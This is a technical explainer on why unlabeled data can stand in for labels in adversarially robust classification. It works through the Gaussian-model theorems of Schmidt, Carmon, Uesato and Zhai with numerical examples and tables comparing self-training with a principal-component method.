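# Why unlabeled data can replace labels in adversarially robust learning: the theory and its limits

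## Robust error and the extra examples it demands

A classifier is a rule, usually learned from examples, that assigns a label to an input, such as the name of an animal to a photograph. Classifiers with high accuracy on ordinary inputs often fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to fool the classifier. In an image, the alteration can be too faint for a person to see, yet a network that labeled the original correctly may mislabel the altered copy with high confidence. Researchers first studied adversarial examples in spam filters and malware detectors, and later found them in image classification, question answering and speech recognition. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, point out that some alterations that fool one network also fool networks of different design, so an attacker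 can fool a system without access to its parameters.

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that, in a very simple model of data, a classifier that resists small alterations needs many more training examples than one that only has to be accurate, whatever the training method. Most early work on robustness had looked for stronger attacks and better defenses, and assumed that a training set large enough for accuracy was also large enough for robustness. The later work on unlabeled data starts from the 2018 theorem.

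### Standard error and robust error

Let f be a classifier, and let inputs x and their correct labels y be drawn in pairs from a fixed distribution. The standard error of f is the probability that it mislabels an unaltered input, so that f(x) ≠ y. Its robust error is the probability that f(x′) ≠ y for at least one allowed alteration x′ of x. Which alterations are allowed is a choice, and much of the theory uses ℓ∞ perturbations of size ε, which can change every coordinate of x at once, each by at most ε. In an image, every pixel may become a little lighter or darker. Since x′ = x is also allowed, robust error is never lower than standard error.

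Standard and robust error can behave very differently on the same training set. Schmidt and colleagues used adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs. They searched for a perturbation of each training image that raised the current network's loss, then trained the network on the perturbed image. The network eventually fit the training images fully, even under attack. On new images it was right about 87% of the time without an attack but only 47% of the time with one, a gap in robustness between training and new images that one would expect if the training set were too small. Schmidt and colleagues also varied the size of the training set over a wide range on SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 images of digits. Standard accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did.

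Curves of this kind depend on the network and the attack, and they don't rule out that a better algorithm could need less data. Settling that question requires a model simple enough for a proof about sample complexity, the number of training examples a learner needs to reach a given error.

### The Gaussian model

The model has two equally likely classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Given the label, the input is a vector of d numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean yμ and covariance σ²I, so each coordinate has independent noise of variance σ². The two classes form round clouds of points centered at μ and −μ. The learner does not know μ.

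Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, set the scale of the model as follows:

‖μ‖² = d,  σ² = √(n₀d),  0 < ε < 1/2.

The first condition makes a typical coordinate of μ about 1 in size, so an adversary limited to ε < 1/2 shifts a coordinate by less than half of that. The variance σ² controls how much the two clouds overlap. The number n₀ is only another way of writing σ², but a convenient one, because it turns out to be roughly the number of labels that gives non-trivial standard accuracy. The regime of interest is √(d/n₀) much larger than 1/ε², which means far more dimensions than n₀. (Schmidt and colleagues took σ proportional to d^(1/4), which amounts to holding n₀ constant.)

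For example, if d = 1,000,000, n₀ = 1 and ε = 1/4, then σ is about 32, while the two class means differ by only about 2 in a typical coordinate. A single coordinate is therefore almost useless for telling the classes apart, and a classifier can succeed only by adding up weak evidence from very many of them.

A linear classifier does exactly this. It has a weight vector θ and outputs sign(θᵀx), so it errs when y·θᵀx is negative. In the Gaussian model y·θᵀx is normal with mean μᵀθ and standard deviation σ‖θ‖, for either value of y. Hence

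standard error = Q( μᵀθ / (σ‖θ‖) ),

where Q(t) is the upper tail of the standard normal distribution, the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. The quantity μᵀθ/(σ‖θ‖) is the signal-to-noise ratio of the classifier. Doubling θ leaves it unchanged; only the direction of θ matters.

Now let an adversary add a vector ν with no coordinate larger than ε in absolute value. The classifier's score becomes

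y·θᵀ(x + ν) = y·θᵀx + Σⱼ yθⱼνⱼ.

The adversary wants the last sum to be as low as possible and can choose each νⱼ separately. The term yθⱼνⱼ is lowest when νⱼ has the full size ε and the opposite sign to yθⱼ, and it then equals −ε|θⱼ|. The worst perturbation is therefore ν = −ε·sign(yθ), and it lowers the score by ε‖θ‖₁, where ‖θ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The input x plays no part in this choice, so one and the same perturbation is the worst for every member of a class. The mean of the score drops by ε‖θ‖₁ while its spread stays as it was, and so

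robust error = Q( (μᵀθ − ε‖θ‖₁) / (σ‖θ‖) ).

Since ‖θ‖₁ is at most √d·‖θ‖, the adversary can lower the signal-to-noise ratio by at most ε√d/σ = ε(d/n₀)^(1/4). This bound is about 8 in the numerical example, although the adversary changes each coordinate by less than a hundredth of the noise already in it. Such small changes can have a large effect because they all push in the same direction, while the noise partly cancels across coordinates and its sum grows only like √d.

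The classifier with the lowest standard error is θ = μ. Its standard error is Q((d/n₀)^(1/4)) and its robust error is at most Q((1 − ε)(d/n₀)^(1/4)). Both go to zero as d/n₀ grows, so when d/n₀ is large, the classifier that does best on unaltered inputs is also nearly perfectly robust. Carmon and colleagues observe that accuracy and robustness are aligned here, because any θ with a high enough signal-to-noise ratio is also robust. The hard part is estimating the direction of μ closely enough from a finite number of examples.

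### How many labels are enough

The obvious estimate is the average of yᵢxᵢ over n labeled examples. Multiplication by the label flips the negative class onto the positive one, so that each yᵢxᵢ is a noisy copy of μ, and averaging brings the noise variance in each coordinate down to σ²/n. In high dimension μᵀθ is then close to d and ‖θ‖² close to d + dσ²/n, which gives

signal-to-noise ratio ≈ 1 / √( √(n₀/d) + n₀/n ).

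When d is much larger than n₀, the first term under the root is small, and the ratio is about 1 at n = n₀. Carmon and colleagues use this to prove, with some margin for unlucky samples, that n₀ labels are enough for an expected standard error of at most 1/3.

Robustness requires many more labels, because the ratio must exceed the ε(d/n₀)^(1/4) that the adversary can remove. So n must be larger than n₀ by a factor of about ε²√(d/n₀). The second half of the proposition shows that with 4ε²√(d/n₀)·n₀ labels, the expected robust error is at most 0.001. Both halves hold when ε²√(d/n₀) is above some fixed constant.

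In the example with a million coordinates, one labeled input gives a ratio of about 1 and a standard error of about 16%. The adversary can lower this ratio by roughly 6, which makes the robust error practically 100%. With 250 labels, the number given by the proposition's formula, the same learning rule reaches a ratio of about 14. The adversary can then lower the ratio by at most 8, so hardly any errors remain.

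Very small perturbations do not require extra examples. Schmidt and colleagues scaled the problem so that a single labeled example yields 1% standard error, and that example also yields 1% robust error as long as ε is at most d^(−1/4)/4. For larger ε, their upper bound on the number of examples needed grows as ε²√d.

### Why no other learning rule escapes

Averaging might simply waste data. Schmidt and colleagues proved that it wastes little, up to a logarithm. In the notation of Carmon and colleagues, if the number n of labeled examples satisfies

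n ≤ n₀·ε²√(d/n₀) / (8 log d),

then every learning rule has an expected robust error of at least ½(1 − 1/d). The rule may output any classifier, linear or not, and may use unlimited computation. A classifier that ignores its input and always answers +1 has a robust error of exactly 1/2, so below this threshold the labels buy next to no robustness.

The expectation includes a random draw of μ from the normal distribution N(0, I), so its squared length is close to d. Some averaging over μ is necessary because, for any fixed μ, the rule that outputs sign(μᵀx) uses no data and would violate a bound stated for that μ alone. The theorem is about rules that have to work for most values of μ. Schmidt and colleagues note that this leaves a possible way around the bound on real images, since a training method with the right prior knowledge built in could need fewer examples.

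The proof considers an observer who has seen the n examples but not μ. Given those examples, μ is normally distributed around a best guess m. To this observer, a new input from the positive class follows a normal distribution centered at m, and one from the negative class follows a normal distribution centered at −m with the same spread. If no coordinate of m exceeds ε in size, the adversary can subtract m from every positive input and add m to every negative one. Both classes then have the same distribution, centered at zero, and no classifier can do better than chance. When n is small, m tends to be close to zero, because each coordinate is normal with variance n/(σ² + n). The largest of the d coordinates exceeds the typical one by a factor of order √(log d), so it stays below ε until n reaches the order of ε²σ²/log d. This is the bound above, since ε²σ² equals n₀·ε²√(d/n₀).

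The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of 32 log d, which is large at moderate sizes. In the running example, the theorem's condition allows less than one label. The sharper formula behind it gives a robust error close to 1/2 for one or two labels but almost no bound for three or more, while the guarantee for averaging begins at 250 labels. The theorem is better read as a statement about growth in d: with ε and n₀ fixed, the number of labels needed for a robust classifier grows at least as fast as √d/log d, while the number needed for standard accuracy does not grow.

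This result may not fully carry over to other data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied a model with coordinates of ±1 in which each coordinate agrees with the pattern of its class slightly more often than not. One example again suffices for standard accuracy, and linear classifiers again need on the order of √d examples, up to a logarithmic factor, to be robust. But if a learner first rounds every coordinate to +1 or −1, which erases any perturbation smaller than 1, a single example is enough for robustness too. Rounding also reduced the data requirement on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that are almost black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. A larger training set can also widen the gap in generalization between a robust model and a standard one, according to a proof by Chen and colleagues cited in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020). Still,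 the Gaussian result proves that robustness can require many more examples, even for an ordinary distribution.

### Examples without labels

Every example so far has been a labeled pair (x, y). An unlabeled example is the input x alone. Inputs are often easy to collect in bulk, but labeling them correctly usually takes somebody's time. Semi-supervised learning is the branch of machine learning concerned with learning from a few labeled examples and many unlabeled ones.

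Self-training is probably the oldest method of semi-supervised learning, according to *Introduction to Semi-Supervised Learning* (Chapelle, 2006). It trains a first classifier on the labeled data, uses it to label the unlabeled inputs, and trains a final classifier on the result. The first classifier's labels are called pseudo-labels, and some of them are wrong. The idea goes back at least to *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines* (Scudder, 1965), which analyzed a machine that learns to detect an unknown, fixed pattern. With a teacher, the machine converges to the optimal detector. When it learns from its own output instead, it no longer converges to the optimum but performs almost as well in practical cases. Many current versions repeat the procedure. *Self-Training* (2022), a survey, describes a loop that pseudo-labels part of the unlabeled pool in each round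 until the pool is empty. Carmon and colleagues use a single round. For neural networks, they use standard training for the first classifier and robust training for the final one, and call this robust self-training.

The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues applies to the total number of inputs, labeled or not. Anyone who holds labeled examples can discard some of the labels, so a mixture of labeled and unlabeled inputs can never be more useful than the same number of labeled ones. Methods that use unlabeled data must therefore still collect as many inputs as the bound requires, but the bound leaves open how many of them need labels. In the Gaussian model, n₀ labels are already enough to train a classifier that is right about two times in three or better, so most of the pseudo-labels it produces are correct.

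## Self-training with a few labels in the Gaussian model

Carmon and colleagues proved that in the Gaussian model a learner can treat pseudo-labels almost as if they were real labels. Their Theorem 2 is about the following procedure, which starts from n labeled examples and m unlabeled inputs:

1. Average yᵢxᵢ over the labeled examples. The result, w, is the weight vector of the first classifier.
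2. Give each unlabeled input xᵢ the pseudo-label ŷᵢ = sign(wᵀxᵢ).
3. Average ŷᵢxᵢ over the unlabeled inputs. The result, θ, is the weight vector of the final classifier.

The labeled examples play no part in step 3, which keeps the proof simple. The theorem guarantees an expected robust error of at most 0.001 if

n ≥ n₀  and  m ≥ 288·ε²√(d/n₀)·n₀,

provided that ε²√(d/n₀) is above some universal constant. With labels alone, the same averaging rule came with the same guarantee at 4ε²√(d/n₀)·n₀ labels. Self-training therefore cuts the number of labels by a factor of 4ε²√(d/n₀) and multiplies the number of other inputs by 72. The saving grows without limit as d grows, while the price stays at 72.

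### Wrong pseudo-labels shorten the estimate

An unlabeled input still has a true label yᵢ, which the learner does not see, so xᵢ = yᵢμ + zᵢ, where zᵢ is noise with variance σ² in each coordinate. Multiplying by the pseudo-label gives

ŷᵢxᵢ = (ŷᵢyᵢ)μ + ŷᵢzᵢ.

The factor ŷᵢyᵢ is +1 if the pseudo-label is correct and −1 if it is wrong. A correct pseudo-label therefore adds a copy of μ to the sum, and a wrong one adds a copy of −μ, which cancels one of the correct ones. The average over all m inputs is

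θ = γμ + δ,  with γ = 1 − 2·(share of wrong pseudo-labels),

where δ is the average of the noise terms ŷᵢzᵢ. If 10 out of 100 pseudo-labels are wrong, γ is 0.8.

So mistakes make the signal shorter, but it still points along μ. A linear classifier depends only on the direction of its weight vector, so a shorter signal would do no harm if there were no noise. With noise, the same δ turns the weight vector further away from μ when the signal is shorter. Averaging over more inputs compensates for this by making δ smaller too.

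This works only if γ stays well above zero. With at least n₀ labels, the first classifier has a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 1/2, except with a small probability that vanishes as d/n₀ grows. Its standard error is then at most Q(1/2) ≈ 0.31, which Carmon and colleagues round up to 1/3, so the expected value of γ is at least 1/3. A particular batch of inputs may have more mistakes than expected, but γ falls below 1/6 only if more than 5/12 of the pseudo-labels are wrong. (The printed appendix reverses the inequality and has "less than 5/12".) Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent, bounded variables deviates from its expected value, limits the probability that γ falls below 1/6 to at most e^(−m/72), which is practically zero for a batch of several thousand inputs.

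### Noise that depends on the pseudo-labels

The pseudo-labels depend on the noise, because the first classifier computes ŷᵢ from xᵢ, which contains zᵢ. If they were independent of it, δ would be an average of m independent normal vectors, and its squared length, about dσ²/m, would vanish as m grows. But noise in the direction of w makes the pseudo-label +1 more likely. Noise in the opposite direction makes −1 more likely, and multiplying by −1 reverses that noise. So ŷᵢzᵢ points towards w on average, and averaging over more inputs does not remove this bias.

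The proof confines the problem to a single coordinate. It rotates the coordinate system so that the first axis points along w. The noise has the same distribution in the new coordinates, because it is normal with equal variance in every direction. Now the pseudo-label depends only on the first coordinate of xᵢ, and the noise in the other d − 1 coordinates is independent of it. Multiplying symmetric noise by an independent sign does not change its distribution, so in each of these coordinates the average is normal with variance σ²/m, exactly as it would be with true labels. (This step relies on w coming from separate, labeled data. If the unlabeled inputs had helped to choose w, the argument would fail.)

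For the first coordinate a cruder bound is enough. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of the average of ŷᵢzᵢ is at most the average of the squares, which is about σ². With high probability, then,

‖δ‖² ≤ 2σ²(d + m)/m = 2σ²d/m + 2σ².

(The appendix prints ≥ for this inequality at one point and the correct sign in a later proof.) The first term shrinks as the learner adds inputs. The second does not, but it is only as large as the noise in one coordinate, while the squared length of μ is d. Since σ² = √(n₀d), the ratio σ²/d is √(n₀/d), which is small in the regime of interest.

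The noise could also point against μ and cancel part of the signal. By the same inequality, |μᵀδ| is at most √2·σ‖μ‖ with high probability, so the noise can effectively lower γ by at most √2·(n₀/d)^(1/4), which also goes to zero as d/n₀ grows.

As the number of unlabeled inputs grows, the angle between θ and μ levels off at a small positive value, although Carmon and colleagues write in their proof outline that it goes to zero. *Statistical and Algorithmic Insights for Semi-supervised Learning with Self-training* (Oymak and Gulcu, 2020) analyzes the same pseudo-label average and gives upper and lower bounds on this angle that match in high dimension. In its formula, the lean towards w has length 2σφ(s), where φ is the standard normal density and s is the signal-to-noise ratio of the first classifier. For s = 1 this is about 0.48σ. The formula gives the exact size of the leftover that the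 Cauchy–Schwarz step bounds more loosely. When d/n₀ is large, this leftover hardly matters next to a signal of length γ√d.

### Where the constant 288 comes from

With these bounds, and up to a negligible term of order n₀/d, the inverse square of the signal-to-noise ratio satisfies

σ²‖θ‖²/(μᵀθ)² ≤ √(n₀/d) + (72n₀/m)·(1 + c(n₀/d)^(1/4))

for some fixed number c. The exponent 1/4 is positive, so the correction fades as d grows. (The lemma in the appendix prints it as −1/4, which would make the correction explode.) For an average over n true labels, the second term was n₀/n. In the proof, 72 pseudo-labeled inputs therefore stand in for one labeled example. The number 72 is 2 × 36, where 36 is 1/γ² for the worst case γ = 1/6, and the 2 is slack in the bound on the noise. Multiplying 72 by the 4 in the supervised guarantee gives 288.

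When m equals 288·ε²√(d/n₀)·n₀, the second term is √(n₀/d)/(4ε²), apart from the correction. The first term is no larger than that, because ε is below 1/2. The sum is at most √(n₀/d)/(2ε²), and so the signal-to-noise ratio is at least

√2·ε(d/n₀)^(1/4).

An adversary can lower the ratio by at most ε(d/n₀)^(1/4), which leaves at least 0.41·ε(d/n₀)^(1/4). Robust error falls below 0.001 once this remainder passes about 3.1, which happens when ε²√(d/n₀) reaches roughly 56, or somewhat more with the corrections included. This is why the theorem requires ε²√(d/n₀) to be large. The factor of √2 is needed because a ratio of only ε(d/n₀)^(1/4) could leave nothing after the attack. The last step of the printed proof has a stray factor of 2 under a square root that would produce this weaker ratio. The inequality above does not have that factor, so the theorem is unaffected.

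### Why plain averaging is enough

In these three steps, the learner only estimates the direction of μ. It does no adversarial training, never perturbs an input, and does not need to know ε. Robustness follows because, in the Gaussian model, every linear classifier with a high enough signal-to-noise ratio is also robust.

If all coordinates of μ are equal, the most accurate linear classifier is also the most robust one, so adversarial training has the same target as standard training. In this case, among weight vectors θ of a given length, the one parallel to μ maximizes μᵀθ − ε‖θ‖₁, the average score left after the worst attack. A classifier trained on few labels fails under attack because its estimate of μ is poor, and more inputs improve that estimate whether or not they are perturbed.

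Neural networks trained on photographs do not behave like this. When Carmon and colleagues used standard training in both stages on CIFAR-10, the final network classified 96.4% of unaltered test images correctly, but none under attack. So the theorem explains why pseudo-labels can be good enough, but it does not cover the robust training that networks need in the second stage. One NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Carmon and colleagues called the connection between theory and experiment loose, because real image collections look nothing like two Gaussian clouds.

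Carmon and colleagues note that the guarantee holds for any class proportions. The first classifier errs equally often on both classes, so the expected share of wrong pseudo-labels does not depend on these proportions. Only the lower bound on robust error changes, with the share of the smaller class replacing 1/2.

### An example with ten labels

Let d = 10,000,000, n₀ = 10 and ε = 1/4, and let every coordinate of μ be 1. Then σ² = √(n₀d) = 10,000, so each coordinate of an input has a signal of size 1 and noise with standard deviation 100. The factor ε²√(d/n₀) is 62.5.

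Suppose the learner has ten labeled examples. Averaging them lowers the noise per coordinate to about 32, which is still far larger than the signal. Over ten million coordinates, the weak signals add up to a signal-to-noise ratio of about 1.0, so the standard error is Q(1.0), or about 16%. An adversary can lower this ratio by about 6.3, to −5.3, so fewer than one input in ten million is still classified correctly under attack. The general limit on this reduction is ε√d/σ ≈ 7.9, but an attack reaches it only if all the weights are equal in size, and those of w vary a lot.

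The same classifier is good enough to produce pseudo-labels. About 16% of them are wrong, so γ ≈ 1 − 2 × 0.159 ≈ 0.68. The signal-to-noise ratio of the final classifier is then approximately

1 / √( √(n₀/d) + n₀/(γ²m) ),

which is the formula for labeled data with γ²m in place of n. Each pseudo-labeled input is worth γ² of a labeled one. Here 1/γ² is about 2.1, so about 2.1 pseudo-labeled inputs do the work of one labeled input. The formula of Oymak and Gulcu leads to the same exchange rate, since its signal term is one minus twice the error rate of the first classifier, plus a tiny correction. The rate depends heavily on that error rate. If the first classifier erred on a third of the inputs, it would take 9 pseudo-labeled inputs to replace one labeled input, and at an error rate of 45% it would take 100.

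The table shows what happens as the learner adds unlabeled inputs to the ten labels.

| Unlabeled inputs | Signal-to-noise ratio | Angle between weight vector and μ | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.0 | 88° | almost 100% |
| 900 | 6.3 | 78° | 49% |
| 2,100 | 9.4 | 73° | 0.09% |
| 5,400 | 14.2 | 63° | below 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 180,000 | 29.9 | 19° | practically zero |

A weight vector 73° away from μ is almost perfectly robust in ten million dimensions. Two random directions in that many dimensions are almost exactly perpendicular, so an angle of 73° is much closer than chance would give. With unlimited inputs, the angle would level off at about 1.3° because of the lean towards w.

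The last row of the table is the number of inputs that the theorem requires, 288 × 62.5 × 10 = 180,000. That is roughly 86 times the 2,100 or so that are enough for a robust error of 0.1%. Part of the excess comes from the supervised guarantee, which requires 2,500 labels when about 970 are enough. The rest comes from the exchange rate, which is 72 in the proof but actually about 2.1. The proof allows for γ as low as 1/6 when γ is really 0.68, which raises the rate by a factor of 17, and it also doubles the noise as a safety margin.

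The theorem may not strictly apply to this example even with 180,000 inputs, because Carmon and colleagues do not give a value for the constant that ε²√(d/n₀) must exceed. With these numbers, the inequalities in the proof bound the robust error at about 0.2%, slightly above the theorem's 0.1%. The correction √2·(n₀/d)^(1/4) is 0.045, which is not negligible next to 1/6. Theorem 2 is a good guide to how the requirement grows with d, n₀ and ε, but not to how many inputs to collect.

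The exchange rate also implies that with fewer than about 21 unlabeled inputs, the final classifier is worse than the first, because the final average is worth less than the ten labels it replaces. Oymak and Gulcu describe such a threshold for repeated self-training, in which each round pseudo-labels a fresh batch with the latest classifier. Further rounds help only if every batch is larger than a minimum size, which depends on the initial classifier. In the example, one round with 2,100 inputs already gives a classifier that almost never errs on unaltered inputs. It could label a second batch with almost no mistakes, so those inputs would be worth as much as labeled ones.

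Another way to improve the exchange rate is to discard uncertain pseudo-labels. The first classifier is wrong most often on inputs for which wᵀx is close to zero, and Oymak and Gulcu show that rejecting these inputs can improve the final classifier. The gain here is modest, since according to their formula, discarding the least certain 22% of the inputs would lower the rate from about 2.15 to about 1.94.

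On images, the opposite strategy can work. *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction* (Ghosh, Xu and Zhang, 2025) favors unlabeled inputs near the first network's decision boundary, but keeps some others to avoid overfitting to the boundary. Its best methods reached nearly the same robust accuracy with five to ten times less unlabeled data. The two findings are compatible because the second stage differs. Averaging treats all inputs alike, so an input's usefulness depends on how reliable its pseudo-label is. In adversarial training, an input far from the boundary contributes little, since a small perturbation would not change its label.

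### More data, but not more labels

Could a cleverer method than self-training manage with fewer inputs in total? The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues limits the possible saving, because it counts unlabeled inputs along with labeled ones. If

n + m ≤ n₀·ε²√(d/n₀) / (8 log d),

the expected robust error is at least ½(1 − 1/d), whatever the method and however the total divides into labeled and unlabeled inputs. Carmon and colleagues use this way of counting themselves, in a proof about batches that contain irrelevant inputs.

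Together with Theorem 2, this result shows that robustness in the Gaussian model requires more data but not more labels. When ε and n₀ are fixed, the total number of inputs a robust classifier needs grows at least like √d/log d. Self-training succeeds with a number that grows like √d, while the number of labels stays at n₀.

A few labels are enough because the learner can get most of what it needs from the inputs alone. The covariance matrix of the inputs is σ²I + μμᵀ, so they vary most along the line through μ and −μ. Principal component analysis, which estimates the direction of greatest variance, can find this line without labels, but it cannot determine which end belongs to the positive class. Carmon and colleagues mention it as an alternative to self-training, along with expectation–maximization, which alternates between guessing the labels and re-estimating the means. They describe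 their own procedure as similar to two steps of expectation–maximization.

For concrete sizes, the lower bound is much less informative than the upper bound. In the example with ten million dimensions, 8 log d is about 129, which is larger than the factor ε²√(d/n₀) = 62.5. The lower bound then applies only to totals of up to four inputs, fewer than the ten labels needed for standard accuracy. It exceeds n₀ only once d reaches about 50 million, and reaches ten times n₀ only when d is about 9 billion.

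Much of this weakness comes from simplifying the formula. Before the simplification, Schmidt and colleagues had a lower bound of half the probability that the largest absolute value among d standard normal variables is at most ε√(1 + σ²/n), where n now counts all the inputs. In the example, this gives 50% for ten inputs, 40% for twenty and 0.2% for twenty-five. So no learning rule can be robust with just ten labeled inputs, at least on average over the possible values of μ, and the unlabeled inputs achieve something that the ten labels could not. Beyond about twenty inputs, the formula no longer rules out a robust classifier, but self-training needs about 900 before it does better than always giving the same answer. Between those totals, neither result settles whether another method could succeed. The sharper formula reaches ten times n₀ at around 400 million dimensions, still far more than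 the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image.

### A recent use of the result

The square-root law still serves as a theoretical argument for new training methods. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, want to reduce the loss of ordinary accuracy that usually comes with adversarial training. Part of their method is consistency regularization, which trains a network to respond consistently to different variants of the same input. To justify it, they define an estimator for the Gaussian model that is the same two-stage average as above, apart from its scale, and state that O(√d) unlabeled inputs close the gap between standard and robust learning. (They describe this gap as a difference in error that grows like √d/log d. It must be a difference in the number of examples, since an error rate cannot exceed 1.) They cite Carmon and colleagues, but their proof rests on a parallel theorem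 for a single label by Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*

The theorem gives Wang and colleagues' method less support than it seems to, because it requires fresh inputs drawn independently of the labeled ones. They follow earlier work and use altered copies of the training images instead, since comparisons of adversarial training methods conventionally exclude extra data. In the Gaussian model such copies could not close the gap. A program that copies n inputs without knowing μ is part of a learning rule for n examples, so the lower bound for n examples applies no matter how many copies it makes. On photographs the copies may still help, because whoever designs the alterations has prior knowledge about the classes, for instance that a mirrored photograph of a dog still shows a dog. Schmidt and colleagues thought this kind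 of knowledge might get around their bound, but it is unrelated to the O(√d) unlabeled inputs in the theorem.

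## Learning from one labeled example

If n₀ is 1 or less, Carmon and colleagues' theorem already covers a learner with one label. Two other papers from 2019 treat this case directly. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* proves a result for self-training. Zhai and colleagues instead find the line through the two class means without labels, and use the one label only to decide which end of the line belongs to the positive class.

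### Self-training from a single label

Theorem 1 of Uesato and colleagues is about the same two-stage average as before, now with n = 1. It assumes that μ has length √d and that σ is at most d^(1/4)/32. With high probability, the final classifier then has a robust error of at most 1% if

m ≥ c·ε²√d

for a fixed constant c. The appendix gives numbers. For ε between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4, 256·ε²√d unlabeled inputs are enough, and for smaller ε the requirement is 100 inputs.

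This is the case of constant n₀. Since σ² = √(n₀d), the condition on σ is equivalent to n₀ ≤ 32⁻⁴, or about one millionth. An n₀ below 1 only measures how little noise there is and can't be read as a number of examples. In high dimension, a classifier trained on one label has a signal-to-noise ratio of about 1/√n₀, and 99% accuracy requires a ratio of only 2.33. An n₀ of 0.18 would therefore be enough, so the factor of 32 mostly serves to simplify the proof. Carmon and colleagues allow a σ 32 times as large with one label (n₀ = 1), but they don't specify how large ε²√(d/n₀) has to be.

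With so little noise, the unlabeled inputs are often unnecessary. At the highest noise level that Theorem 1 allows and with ε = 1/4, the Gaussian model's formulas imply that a classifier trained on one labeled example is robust up to about 236 million dimensions. Unlabeled inputs can help only above that dimension. The guarantee also holds "with high probability" only when there are many unlabeled inputs, because the bound on the probability of failure contains the term 0.996^m, where m is the number of these inputs. With 100 inputs this term is 0.67, so the theorem guarantees success in only about one run in three. It takes about 1,150 inputs to bring the term below 1%.

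Uesato and colleagues' proof has the advantage of holding for any first classifier that is more than 99% accurate and was trained on separate data. Carmon and colleagues need the first classifier to be linear, because they rotate the coordinates to separate the pseudo-labels from most of the noise. Uesato and colleagues instead consider all 2^m ways of assigning pseudo-labels to m inputs. For any fixed assignment, the average noise vector is normally distributed, and they show that it is short for all assignments at once. This doesn't depend on how the first classifier chose the pseudo-labels. The drawback is that the part of the noise that more inputs cannot remove is larger, about 3.7σ in the proof instead of √2·σ.

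### A line from the inputs and a sign from the label

The inputs have covariance σ²I + μμᵀ, so their variance is σ² + d along μ and σ² in any perpendicular direction. In the earlier example with ten million dimensions, n₀ = 10 and σ² = 10,000, the variance along μ is about a thousand times the variance in any perpendicular direction, which makes the line through μ and −μ easy to identify without labels. A label is still needed to supply one bit of information, which end of the line is positive, because replacing μ by −μ leaves the distribution of the inputs unchanged.

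Zhai and colleagues turn this into a method. They compute the first principal component of the unlabeled inputs, the unit vector v that maximizes the sum of (vᵀxᵢ)². They then use the one labeled example (x, y) to choose the sign of the weight vector, which is v if y·vᵀx is positive and −v if it is negative. Their Theorem 4 states that when σ is of order d^(1/4), ε ≤ 1/2 and d is large enough, on the order of d unlabeled inputs suffice for a robust error of at most 1% with high probability.

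The first lemma bounds the distance between v and μ/√d, the unit vector along μ, once v points to the correct side. If m > d and σ√((σ² + d)/(md)) is below 1/128, then with high probability

‖v − μ/√d‖ ≤ c₀·σ√((σ² + d)/(md)) + c₃.

Here c₀ is a fixed constant, and c₃ is a margin that affects the probability of failure. Zhai and colleagues set c₃ to 1/2, which corresponds to an angle of about 29° between v and μ.

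According to the second lemma, one labeled point is enough to fix the sign. For a unit vector v, the score y·vᵀx is normal with mean vᵀμ and standard deviation σ. If the distance between v and μ/√d is at most τ, then vᵀμ is at least √d(1 − τ²/2), and the probability of choosing the wrong sign is at most

exp( −d(1 − τ²/2)² / (2σ²) ).

The third lemma, from Schmidt and colleagues, is that a direction close to μ is robust. An attack lowers the score of a unit vector by at most ε√d, so the average score after the attack is at least √d(1 − τ²/2 − ε). With τ = 1/2 and ε = 1/2, this is 0.375·√d, which is far more than the noise σ when d/n₀ is large.

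The same label helps far more here than in self-training. In the example, a classifier trained on one labeled input has to estimate ten million coordinates from it and mislabels about 38% of new inputs. If the learner already knows the line, the labeled input only has to fall on the correct side of the origin. Even if v is 73° away from μ, the learner picks the wrong sign with probability below 10⁻²⁰.

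### Does the principal component really need d inputs?

The proven guarantee for the principal component requires on the order of d unlabeled inputs, while the one for self-training requires only on the order of √d. The bound in the first lemma suggests that the principal component also needs only about √d. When σ² is much smaller than d, the error term is close to σ/√m, so for σ of order d^(1/4) it is small once m is well above √d. The order d comes from a separate condition, m > d, in a general theorem that Zhai and colleagues take from Martin Wainwright's textbook *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2019).

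To see what happens when m is smaller than d, we can write the principal component as a weighted sum of the inputs, v = Σ aᵢxᵢ. The weights aᵢ are the first eigenvector of the m × m matrix of inner products xᵢᵀxⱼ. For two different inputs, this inner product is yᵢyⱼd plus noise with a standard deviation of about √n₀·d. In the example the signal is ±10 million and the noise about 32 million, so a single pair is weak evidence that two inputs belong to the same class. But each input belongs to m − 1 pairs, and over all of them the signal grows in proportion to m and the noise in proportion to √(n₀m), so the signal exceeds the noise once m is well above n₀. The weights then closely match the true labels, except that all their signs may be flipped. The principal component is then practically the same average of yᵢxᵢ that a learner with m true labels would compute.

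Random matrix theory has a standard formula for the angle between v and μ in such "spiked" covariance models, where one direction has extra variance. It assumes that d and m grow in proportion, so it is only an approximation here, but it agrees with the argument above. In the notation of the Gaussian model it becomes

cos²(angle) ≈ (1 − n₀/m) / (1 + σ²/m),  for m > n₀.

With m true labels, the corresponding formula is 1/(1 + σ²/m). The two formulas differ only by the factor 1 − n₀/m, which is close to 1 in the cases of interest. Both estimates reach a fixed angle when m is of order σ² = √(n₀d), so the principal component needs on the order of √d inputs, as self-training does.

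The table compares how many inputs the methods need for a robust error of about 0.1% in the example, according to these approximate formulas.

| Method | Labels | Unlabeled inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Average with true labels | 970 | none |
| Self-training | 10 | 2,100 |
| Self-training | 1 | 16,000 |
| Principal component and sign | 1 | 980 |

The conditions of the first lemma would require more than 160 million inputs here, because the threshold of 1/128 is even stricter than m > d. In fact, about 980 are enough, only ten or so more than with true labels. Self-training needs the extra inputs because it keeps the first classifier's mistakes, which are frequent when that classifier has seen only one label.

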